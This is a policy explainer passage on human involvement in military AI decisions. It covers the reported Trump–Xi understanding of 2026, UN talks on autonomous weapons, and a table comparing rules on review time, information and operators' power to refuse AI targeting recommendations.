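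On 20 November 2026, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This understanding was broader than the Biden–Xi statement of two years earlier, but Voice of America reported that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks.

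The scope of the agreement between Trump and Xi on military AI is uncertain. The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes Bessent as referring to military decisions that the technology itself makes. Read literally, that might exclude decision-support systems, because a person formally decides. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) describes the agreement as a bar on AI launching major strikes by itself, and notes that neither side has explained how it will work. Under each of these descriptions, a person who clicks "accept" after two seconds would count as involved.

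### The UN talks and what the rules leave out

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. The treaty's expert group on autonomous weapons works by consensus, so one country can block a text. In its 2023 report, the group said states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and should train its operators. Drafts from 2025 call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group had until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to formulate the elements of a possible agreement.

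Limits on area and duration reduce what an operator has to supervise, but they don't guarantee time to judge a particular target. The talks also concern weapons that select and attack targets on their own, so they mostly don't cover decision-support systems.

| Rule or statement | Covers decision support? | Time for review | Information | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Only as part of a weapon system | No minimum | Clear interface, system status | Operators can switch functions off; no protection for refusal |
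| Senate committee's draft (2026) | Unclear; it refers to military AI | No minimum described | Monitoring data, targeting records | Means to intervene or shut down |
| US nuclear policy | Yes, where it informs the president | Not specified | Not specified | Human in the loop; refusal not mentioned |
| US–China statement (2024) | No | Not specified | Not specified | Human control, undefined |
| Bessent's account (2026) | Possibly | Not specified | Not specified | Human involvement, undefined |
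| UN expert group's report (2023) | Mostly not | Limits how long the weapon operates, not how fast people decide | Operator training | Not specified |

Military units could set some of the details of human review themselves. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, compares allied policies and offers five draft procedures for units that use AI targeting, because formal doctrine does not yet provide any. A unit's procedure can specify how many minutes a lieutenant has to review each target, which images must be on the screen, and whom to phone after refusing to approve it.
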